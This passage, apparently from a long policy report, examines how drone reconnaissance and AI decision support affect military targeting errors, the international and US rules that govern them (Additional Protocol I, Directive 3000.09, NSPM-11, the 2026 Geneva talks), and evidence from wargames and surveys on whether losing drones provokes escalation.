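The Pentagon's report would settle some of this, but it had not been published by October. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a version in April, according to members of Congress. In October people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the defence secretary's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. President Trump had already told Fox News that he doubted there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted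 that old intelligence might have played a part.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

Officers may accept a label because checking it takes time, and also because they expect the system to be right. Wood and colleagues list this second tendency, automation bias, among the common objections to decision support systems, along with action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. The two biases can reinforce each other. If a screen shows a target and a weapon that can reach it, an officer already has a reason and a method for acting, but must find any reason to wait himself.

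In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published one of the largest experiments on automation bias in national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received advice they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how well tested and confident the adviser was said to be, and recorded who changed their answers.

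Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most experienced. This suggests that a short introductory course could make some officers less careful if it persuades them that the software works but doesn't teach them when it fails.

The participants were members of the public, not targeting officers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Soldiers have training and a chain of command, which could make them more careful, but they also work while tired and under pressure to produce targets. The experiment shows that automation bias can arise in a military identification task, but it does not measure how often that bias leads to a wrongful strike.

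A military staff could measure that risk by testing its own officers on old cases with known answers, for example 100 cases of which the software gets 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Officers' errors without software | Officers' errors with software |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cases the software gets right | 12 | 2 |
| 10 cases the software gets wrong | 3 | 7 |
| All 100 cases | 15 | 9 |

The software reduces total errors from 15 to nine, but in the cases where the software is wrong, the officers' errors rise from three to seven. This increase is automation bias, and someone who saw only the totals would miss it and judge the software a success. The staff may well keep the software if the seven errors are mostly missed trucks, but if they include schools that the software labels as barracks, its building labels need another check before anyone uses them.

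The staff would also have to run the test at the speed of real operations, because officers who notice three of the software's ten errors with ten minutes per case may notice fewer with one minute.

Jules Hurst, writing in the Modern War Institute collection on autonomy, argues that people who work with an algorithm must know roughly how accurate it is in different situations. Pattern-matching software works reliably only in conditions that resemble its training. Hurst would let software that identifies objects run unsupervised only if the likely harm from a mistake is reversible or small compared with the benefit, or if an operator can limit the risk. A missile strike on a wrongly identified building fails this standard, while a spam filter meets it because the user can recover a lost message.

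The same caution should apply to older technology. A busy officer can trust an entry in a 1980s database in the same way as the output of an AI system. Replacing MIDB with MARS will not remove that habit, but the new system could help if it shows each reviewer how old the information is and connects notes like the one from 2019.

### The case for watching longer

Supporters of persistent surveillance can argue that these failures are a reason to use more of it. The pilot of a fast jet may see a target for only a few minutes while worrying about fuel and missiles. A drone crew can follow a vehicle for hours in relative safety and wait until it leaves a village. If a child walks into view, the crew can hold fire without endangering soldiers or pilots, as long as the target is not threatening anyone at that moment.

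In Uruzgan and Kabul, commanders could have watched for longer but believed that they were running out of time. The troops near Khod expected an attack, and the forces in Kabul were trying to prevent a second bombing. More watching might have helped in both cases, but commanders have to weigh the value of another hour against the harm a real attacker could do in that time. A crew can reduce the time pressure by moving the threatened troops, closing a road or sending someone to stop the car at a distance. These measures have their own risks, and stopping the car may be impossible in a city that the enemy controls.

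Recordings are another advantage. McHale could compare the Predator crew's words with what the analysts had reported, and Said could look through the video for the child. An artillery attack on a map reference may leave no comparable evidence. Investigators know the errors of these drone strikes in unusual detail partly because cameras and chat systems recorded them, so the two cases alone do not show that drone strikes involve more mistakes than attacks with other weapons.

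A fair comparison of drones and jets would count the attacks that crews called off as well as those that went wrong. Suppose drone crews watch 1,000 suspected targets, reject 300 and attack 700, of which 14 turn out to be civilian. Suppose jet pilots, with less time to look, attack all 1,000 of a similar set and hit 60 civilian targets. The drone crews' record is much better, even though every published inquiry might concern one of their 14 mistakes. Different numbers could reverse the result, and armed forces seldom publish the attacks they decided against.

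Persistent observation also depends on whether the drone can stay overhead. Near the Ukrainian front, interceptors can destroy a reconnaissance drone that stays over one spot for 20 minutes. A crew that has to leave after one pass cannot wait to see whether a family comes out of a house. Long observation was easiest over countries where the opponent could not shoot down a Reaper.

Longer observation would have helped most in Minab, where watching the site for one school morning could have corrected the record. It helped less in Kabul, because the video kept showing the same ambiguous behaviour. An officer deciding whether to extend a flight should therefore ask what the crew might see in the next hour that would change the decision about the strike. If nothing would, he needs an intercept, a local source or a person on the ground.

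### Checks after the strike

The Ukrainian officials who verify hits for the points scheme review footage after an attack, so they can reject a false claim but cannot prevent a mistaken strike. The footage also comes from units that want credit, and a crew that realises it has hit a civilian car earns nothing by submitting the video. High rates of verified hits therefore show that the drones hit something the scheme rewards, but not how carefully anyone checked the target beforehand or how often crews hit the wrong one.

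The American equivalent, battle damage assessment, has three stages. In the first two, analysts check basic facts, including whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. According to Cohen, analysts completed these two stages at Minab within a week and found that the United States was responsible. An attack on a wrongly chosen building can still be accurate in the narrow sense that the missile hit the point planners gave it.

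In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could have. The sources also linked the decision not to order it to an assessment the year before, which had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and angered the White House.

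An investigation after a strike can still prevent later mistakes if its findings reach the people who approve targets. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab attack, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see their findings, according to Cohen's sources. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time.

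## Which rules cover reconnaissance and decision support

International law requires an officer to verify a target whether he learned of it from a scout, a drone or an old database. But most rules written specifically for autonomy apply only to weapons, so they may not cover an unarmed drone or a program that lists targets for an officer to approve, even though both influence what he attacks.

### The duty to verify a target

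The main rule on verification is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If they can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least.

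Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol, while the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards these precautions as customary law, which binds every state. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, revised in July 2023, requires commanders to presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

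When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so the word sets no fixed number of minutes. Suppose a detector flags a vehicle at the edge of a wood, and only 15 percent of its alarms are correct, as in the earlier example. The alarm alone doesn't verify that the vehicle is military. If the drone can safely circle for another look, that look is feasible and the crew should take it. If an interceptor is approaching, a second look may not be feasible, but the officer still can't treat a 15 percent chance as proof.

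A ranked target list can make it harder to obey Article 57's rule on choosing between targets. Suppose software scores three fuel depots at 90, 88 and 87 for military value, and an attack would endanger 40 civilians at the first, five at the second and none at the third. An officer who considers the scores similar must choose the third depot, but if the list shows only military value, he will probably choose the first. The designer who left the danger to civilians off the list has not broken Article 57, because it binds only the people who plan or decide on attacks.

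Software also affects how much time officers have for each target. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. If ten officers each worked ten hours a day, they would have about 17 minutes for each target. Steckler also cites an official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets staffs could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. At 5,000 a day, the same ten officers would have 72 seconds for each target.

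A 72-second check might be all that is feasible for a missile launcher about to drive away, but it is much harder to defend for a building that will still be there tomorrow. Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare a whole target list with recent satellite images in an hour, a staff that has the program can no longer cite lack of time as a reason for skipping the comparison.

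### Whether a detector needs a legal review

Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

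A missile clearly needs a legal review under Article 36, but lawyers disagree about software that only informs an attack. On a narrow reading, the article covers things that cause harm and how forces use them. A broader reading also includes a program that largely determines what a force attacks, because the program is part of the force's method of warfare. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, has argued for reviewing some decision support systems under Article 36. The broader reading has a practical limit, since maps and weather forecasts also inform attacks and reviewing each one would be impractical. A sensible test is how much of the target selection the software does, so a program that ranks targets would need a review more than a camera would.

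A review would probably set conditions of use rather than simply approve or reject a system. Suppose tests show that 90 percent of a detector's alarms are correct in open country, but only 40 percent in towns. The reviewer might let crews in both places use it to decide where to look, require a human check before any attack, and forbid staff from putting unchecked alarms from towns on the shared map. The reviewer would have to repeat the review after a major software update.

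### Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its current text, in effect since 25 January 2023, exempts unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service listed the same exemptions in March 2026.

| System | Review under Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 |
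|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone with a camera | Probably not required | Exempt |
| Unarmed drone with a detector | Disputed | Exempt |
| Separate program that ranks targets for an officer | Disputed | Exempt, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Drone that homes in on a target a person chose | Required | Applies, without senior review |
| Drone that chooses and attacks targets itself | Required | Applies, usually with senior review |

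The exemption depends on whether the aircraft is armed, so the same detector can be exempt on one aircraft and covered on another. If the Air Force installs it on an armed Reaper, it becomes part of a weapon system. The directive also exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. This exemption seems to include an FPV drone that a pilot steers over a fibre-optic cable.

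The developer of a covered system must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and changes to the system can require new tests. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Certain defensive systems that an operator supervises don't need this approval, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected.

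All covered systems must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose, because it leaves open what counts as appropriate. An officer with one minute per target exercises some judgment, but the wording gives no way to tell whether that is enough.

Exempt systems still undergo other tests. US law requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions, and these can take years. Steckler gives the example of the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting support. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012, the helicopter first flew about a year later, and the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. But tests of an aircraft's safety and reliability don't necessarily measure how often its pictures lead an officer to approve the wrong target.

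Some Pentagon guidance covers detectors and target lists too. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and continuous monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance data. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. In February, only three of the ten authorised posts in the office that helps teach the guidelines were filled.

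Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But the results illustrate how little force a memo can have. The audit's director explained that the tenets were not a department instruction, though project staff considered them important.

### American changes since 2025

After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon created a civilian harm policy office and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises commanders' staffs. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close both. Congress had written the centre into law in 2022, so the department can't lawfully abolish it, but it can leave the centre with few staff. In May 2025, according to Steckler, the Pentagon also cut the staff of its weapons testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. These offices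 matter for decision support because their specialists might ask whether a target record is out of date or whether a detector confuses tractors with tanks.

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. In that chapter, AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and forces may one day need completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. Its drafters recognised that AI-supported decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but did not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select targets autonomously.

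On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, whether or not it is part of a weapon. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The memorandum also calls for contracts that stop a supplier from disabling a system the armed forces depend on.

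The memorandum replaced a 2024 Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance. The guidance had restricted the use of AI to estimate civilian harm before an attack unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people. That rule applied directly to decision support, while the new memorandum contains only broader requirements. Officials were to write a more detailed governance policy within 90 days, as well as a classified annex.

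They also had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to be public. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could shorten testing or reduce human judgement over force. Congress had already passed a law, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, that requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive. The law also covers legal reviews, but only for lethal autonomous weapons.

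Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September, equipment that is not a weapon can be much easier to approve. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Although a radio receiver can't shoot anything down, a crew may launch an interceptor at a friendly drone if the receiver labels it as hostile.

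### Britain's broader rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, including software for analysis and planning. It therefore applies to a program that ranks targets, even if that program never controls a weapon. The main defence organisations must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the risks throughout a system's life.

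British policy's wider coverage doesn't necessarily make it stricter. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is as flexible as the American phrase. JSP 936 is also an internal policy that ministers can change. But Britain is legally required to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, whereas the United States reviews them as a matter of policy.

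### What states decided in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In September, a group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

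The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). Because the parties decide by consensus, a single state can block a proposal. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

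The agreement concerns autonomous weapons, and none of the accounts of it mention decision support. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely operated drone may not count as an autonomous weapon if its operator makes all the decisions about targets and force. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing autonomous weapons with Israel's Lavender and a similar system, Gospel. Even the treaty that campaigners wanted might therefore not have restricted a ranked list of targets, as long as a person approved each attack.

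Negotiators could still affect decision support by how they define human intervention. If an officer approves each target on a list after six seconds, one government might say that he chose the targets, and another that the software did. If the definition required a person to have enough time and information to reject a target, the rules would cover some systems that now count as decision support.

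In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers decision support and the processing of reconnaissance data. States that endorse it promise measures such as testing and training, but the declaration is not legally binding.

### Proposals for closing the gap

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande propose treating software as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They point out that the software commanding a group of drones may make the lethal decision, while each drone only carries it out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise wants to update the definitions rather than replace them.

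The CSIS definition would close the gap for software that commands drones by itself. It would not cover a program that ranks targets for an officer, because the officer still intervenes. That program could still mislead the officer. Rules for such software would have to directly address its errors and how officers use it.

| Measure | Applied to a ranked target list | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
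| Logging | Record the software version, the date of each source and who approved the target | Almost none, if the software does it automatically |
| Testing | Measure errors by terrain and type of target, and again after each major update | Days or weeks before use, none during an attack |
| Named responsibility | One officer answers for the data and settings, another for each approval | Little |
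| Limits on use | Require a recent image of every building; forbid attacks on a software alarm alone | Minutes per target |

The Pentagon already requires teams that use AI to write code to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also treat the code as unverified until someone has reviewed it. An officer could treat a proposed target the same way. A log could show him that the newest image was seven years old, though it wouldn't stop him from approving a strike on a school. It would also let investigators find other targets based on the same image.

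Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system to sign an explanation, so that officials can't delay without answering for it. A targeting rule could, in the same way, require a signature from anyone who skips a check. A commander could still decide that a threat is too urgent to wait for a second image, but he would have to record why. However, such a rule could put a junior officer's name on a decision he had no time or authority to change.

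Supporters of faster adoption object that every check takes time and that delay also leads to deaths, since a launcher that escapes during a review may fire an hour later. Bondar and Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from using autonomous systems in combat while the United States deliberates. Steckler treats human oversight as one of eight constraints on how widely the US military can use AI. Faster software does little to shorten the wait for a commander's approval. Pilots told him that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

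Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, nevertheless wants to modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them. He expects trust to determine how widely soldiers use AI. He describes a warship captain who put off an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis because he was unsure he could rely on it in combat. Testing and training before the deployment might have persuaded him to install it. Steckler also blames limited early testing for the poor performance of American Switchblade drones against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

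How much a check slows attacks depends on which targets commanders apply it to. Suppose a staff proposes 40 moving vehicles and ten buildings as targets in a day, and half the vehicles leave within ten minutes. If every target required a ten-minute check, 20 vehicles would leave before the check ended. Checking only the buildings would take 100 minutes of staff time and lose no vehicles. The figures from Iran also suggest that software did not limit the number of attacks. If staffs could process 5,000 targets a day but forces struck only 342, the staffs had time to examine some targets for longer.

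Ukraine has shortened its testing of unmanned systems, and approval that used to take one to two years can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This works for a cheap drone because the crew can see it lose its link or miss. But a staff whose target list wrongly labels a school as a barracks may not learn of the error until a strike has killed children.

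## How unmanned reconnaissance affects escalation

Shooting down a drone kills no crew, so the government that sent it is under less pressure to retaliate. For the same reason, governments are more willing to send drones over disputed territory, and their opponents are more willing to shoot at them. Drones may therefore make incidents less dangerous but more frequent. Experiments support both effects. The overall risk of escalation (an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope) also depends on how many extra flights and shootdowns there are, which the experiments don't measure.

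### What changes when nobody is aboard

A government that sends a crewed aircraft to check whether its neighbour is moving guns into a disputed valley may have to explain a dead pilot to the public or bargain for a captured one. If a drone is shot down instead, the government loses only money and some technology. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state that uses them. The argument probably applies to unarmed drones too, since leaders can tell themselves that these drones threaten nobody.

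The neighbour's air defence officers also expect less trouble if they fire at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. Some of the usual steps before firing don't work with drones. A fighter pilot can fire warning shots where another pilot will see them, but a drone's distant operator may not see them.

A government can keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a lost crew. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. Nobody can test this, but it fits later American behaviour. Washington generally refused to acknowledge drone losses, even though communist governments sometimes paraded the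 wreckage through their capitals.

Drones may also be worse than crewed aircraft at showing resolve. A government that risks a crew shows that it cares about the dispute, while a drone flight commits it to much less. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* treats this change in signalling as a central question. If a rival takes the drone as a sign of indifference and moves its guns forward, the flight has made the crisis worse even though nobody shot at it.

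### Ten crewed flights or a hundred drone flights

The expected number of retaliations is the number of flights, times the chance that the opponent shoots down each aircraft, times the chance that its owner retaliates for a shootdown. A rise in one of these factors can therefore offset a fall in another.

| | Flights | Chance of a shootdown | Chance of retaliation after a loss | Expected retaliations |
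|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Drones replace the same flights | 10 | 5% | 5% | 0.025 |
| Drones fly ten times as often | 100 | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| The opponent also shoots more readily | 100 | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |

If drones only replace crewed aircraft, the risk of escalation falls by 90 percent. If the government flies them ten times as often, the risk returns to its original level. If the opponent is also three times as likely to shoot, the risk is three times the original. To know whether its drones are making a crisis safer, a government therefore has to count the flights it would not have made with a crew.

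The chance of retaliation may also rise as a state loses more drones. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke harsher responses, especially from states with few drones to spare. A hundred flights, each with a 5 percent risk of losing the drone, mean five losses on average. If the chance of retaliation is 5 percent after the first loss and rises by one point with each further loss, those five losses produce 0.35 expected retaliations, compared with 0.25 if the chance stays at 5 percent.

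The calculation also treats all retaliations as equal. A strike on an empty radar site is less likely to start a war than one that kills 50 soldiers. If governments retaliate more mildly for lost drones than for lost crewed aircraft, 100 drone flights could still be safer than ten crewed ones.

### How officers responded in wargames

The most detailed evidence on retaliation comes from wargames that Lin-Greenberg held at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 and describes in *Game of Drones* (2019). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to respond to the same crisis. The fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read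 that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

In the wargames described in Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), all three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. Some players joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border.

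Still, the teams did not treat the drone as worthless. They worried that Katunia would shoot at crewed aircraft next if they did nothing. One team even agreed to destroy the missile site, but later settled on a show of force.

Only seven teams played. If three of them would have recommended strikes whatever kind of aircraft they lost, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games only once in 35 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the games can't show how large the effect is, and Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical conclusions. The players also responded to a script rather than to an opponent who could shoot down another aircraft the next day.

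#### Deaths or the aircraft

The teams that lost a crewed aircraft also lost four people, so the games can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the aircraft. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tried to separate them by surveying 78 military officers. The officers read that a rival had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2 whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers then chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site.

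| Loss | Officers | Chose an airstrike | Chose an airstrike or a show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 21 | 57% | 81% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 19 | 26% | 68% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 19 | 32% | 53% |
| Global Hawk drone | 19 | 21% | 37% |

Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers treat the loss of a crewed aircraft differently from the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survives. The officers' choices about shows of force support this conclusion, but their choices about airstrikes support it much less. Five of 19 officers wanted a strike when the pilot was a prisoner, and four of 19 wanted one after a drone loss. A death seems to matter most for the decision to strike. In his later survey of 158 officers, they also responded more mildly on average to a drone loss than to the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived.

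He also asked the first group about an armed intruder approaching an allied base and ignoring radio calls. When the intruder was a drone, 51 percent considered a shootdown appropriate, compared with 10 percent when it was a crewed jet. In a matching wargame, teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a defecting pilot or a broken radio. Those facing a drone assumed hostile intent more quickly and often skipped warning shots. These officers wanted to avoid escalation, but their choices would produce more shootdowns if drones crossed borders as often as crewed aircraft do.

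#### All three decisions together

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports a 2016 survey of 259 Americans. Given a 50 percent chance of losing the aircraft, about 52 percent would send a drone into disputed territory and about 42 percent would send a crewed aircraft. Support for shooting down the other country's aircraft was 72 percent for a drone and 45 percent for a crewed one. After losing a drone, 23 percent would shoot down the next enemy military aircraft, with or without a crew, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft.

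Multiplying the three shares gives 8.6 percent for drones and 12.1 percent for crewed aircraft. If the shares were the probabilities of each step, drones would be safer per opportunity to fly, but 1.4 times as many opportunities would cancel that advantage. Shares of opinion aren't probabilities, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a fairly small increase in flights could outweigh the reluctance to retaliate.

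The results may also apply less well outside the United States. Among 263 people in India, the kind of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to support for a shootdown or for retaliation, and support for retaliation after a drone loss was much higher than among the Americans. CNAS suggests that people in India are more used to cross-border clashes. Officers could therefore badly misjudge the response if they expect every rival to tolerate the loss of a drone as readily as many American officers would.

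In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drone operations are less likely to escalate into wider conflicts than similar crewed ones. But he also warns of a "moral hazard", because leaders who consider drones cheap may start more confrontations.

### Four incidents and a shootdown over Estonia

In real crises, the person who authorises a flight seldom decides how the other side responds.

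| Incident | Who authorised the flight | Who decided the response | What fed or limited the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran shoots down a US RQ-4, 2019 | American military command | President Trump | He prepared strikes, then cancelled them because of the expected deaths |
| Russian jet hits a US MQ-9, Black Sea, 2023 | American military command | The Biden administration | No deaths; defence ministers talked |
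| Drones over Pyongyang, 2024 | South Korea's president, according to prosecutors | North Korea's leadership | Leaflets and threats, but no attack |
| Russian drones over Poland, 2025 | Russian command; intent disputed | Poland and its NATO allies | Allies shot down drones but did not strike Russia |

The World (2022) argues that the loss of the US Navy's RQ-4 Global Hawk did not start a wider war because nobody was aboard. Trump said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". But he had approved strikes on Iranian targets and called them off minutes beforehand, saying that the roughly 150 deaths he had been told to expect would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States used a cyberattack instead. Similarly, the wargame team that lost a drone agreed to destroy the missile site and then settled for less. Although the aircraft was empty, its loss brought the two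 countries close to open fighting, and the expected Iranian deaths helped to hold Trump back. An Iranian commander later claimed that his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft flying nearby, which matches the officers' greater readiness to shoot at drones.

In March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it, and one struck its propeller, though Russia denied any contact. The drone's remote crew brought it down in the sea, and the United States protested and released the video. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian pilots' conduct would have violated the US-Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. Having no crew aboard therefore limited the response, but it also left a gap in the rules meant to prevent such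 collisions.

The drones flown over Pyongyang in October 2024 dropped leaflets, so the flights were not simply reconnaissance. North Korea accused the South, told artillery units near the border to prepare to fire, and blew up sections of road linking the two countries. South Korean prosecutors later charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol with ordering the flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. He denied this. If the prosecutors are right, the danger came from a leader who wanted escalation and used drones as a cheap way to provoke it. The restraint came from North Korea, whose airspace the drones had entered. Experiments on lost drones don't cover this situation.

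About 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine in September 2025, and Polish and allied forces shot several down. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* notes that this was the first time NATO had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that the foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion deliberate, while Trump suggested it could have been a mistake. Doubt about Russia's intent gave governments a reason not to retaliate, but it could also let Russia test Polish defences without admitting it.

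Soon afterwards three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, and NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. Russia's reactions in 2015 show a similar contrast. It ignored the drone that Turkey shot down in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed jet in November and the pilot died, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions on Turkey. These cases support Lin-Greenberg's argument better than most because the incidents in each pair involved the same countries and happened close together.

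The absence of a war after a drone loss is weak evidence that drones reduce the risk of escalation, because countries seldom go to war over crewed aircraft either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States mobilised forces but did not attack. Suppose one shootdown in 20 leads to war, whether or not the aircraft has a crew. There would still be a 60 percent chance that ten drone shootdowns led to no wars. The Reaper drones the United States lost over Iran in 2026 do not show whether drone losses lead to war, because the two countries were already at war.

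In the most recent case, a NATO fighter shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, the first such shootdown there. The next day Lithuania declared its first red-level air alert when a drone appeared near the Belarusian border, and officials told people in Vilnius to take shelter. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts nine incidents in 2025 and at least 15 in the first five months of 2026, about four times as many per month. A drone over Estonia might be a Russian intruder or a Ukrainian attack drone that jamming had pushed off course. Moscow's reaction depends heavily on which it is, but the pilot deciding whether to fire may not know.

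#### Why counts of intrusions differ

The Fulcrum counts 18 Russian violations of NATO airspace in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. It calls them confirmed, but the count includes drones that its author only strongly suspected were Russian. *The Shadow Fleet's Sky War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the IISS, a London research institute, collected 144 incidents in a study of flights over a dozen NATO states and Ireland between August 2024 and February 2026. According to the article, the institute's researchers argue that Russia ran a deniable reconnaissance campaign from its shadow fleet, the ageing ships it uses to evade sanctions.

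The researchers compared the drone reports with ship movements. A nearby ship is useful evidence only if such ships are usually absent. If a busy coast has one within range on half of all days, about 72 of 144 incidents will coincide with a ship's presence by chance. A government that wants to answer a suspected flight with more than a protest needs better evidence, such as a recovered drone or a video of the launch.

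### Rules for shooting down an intruder

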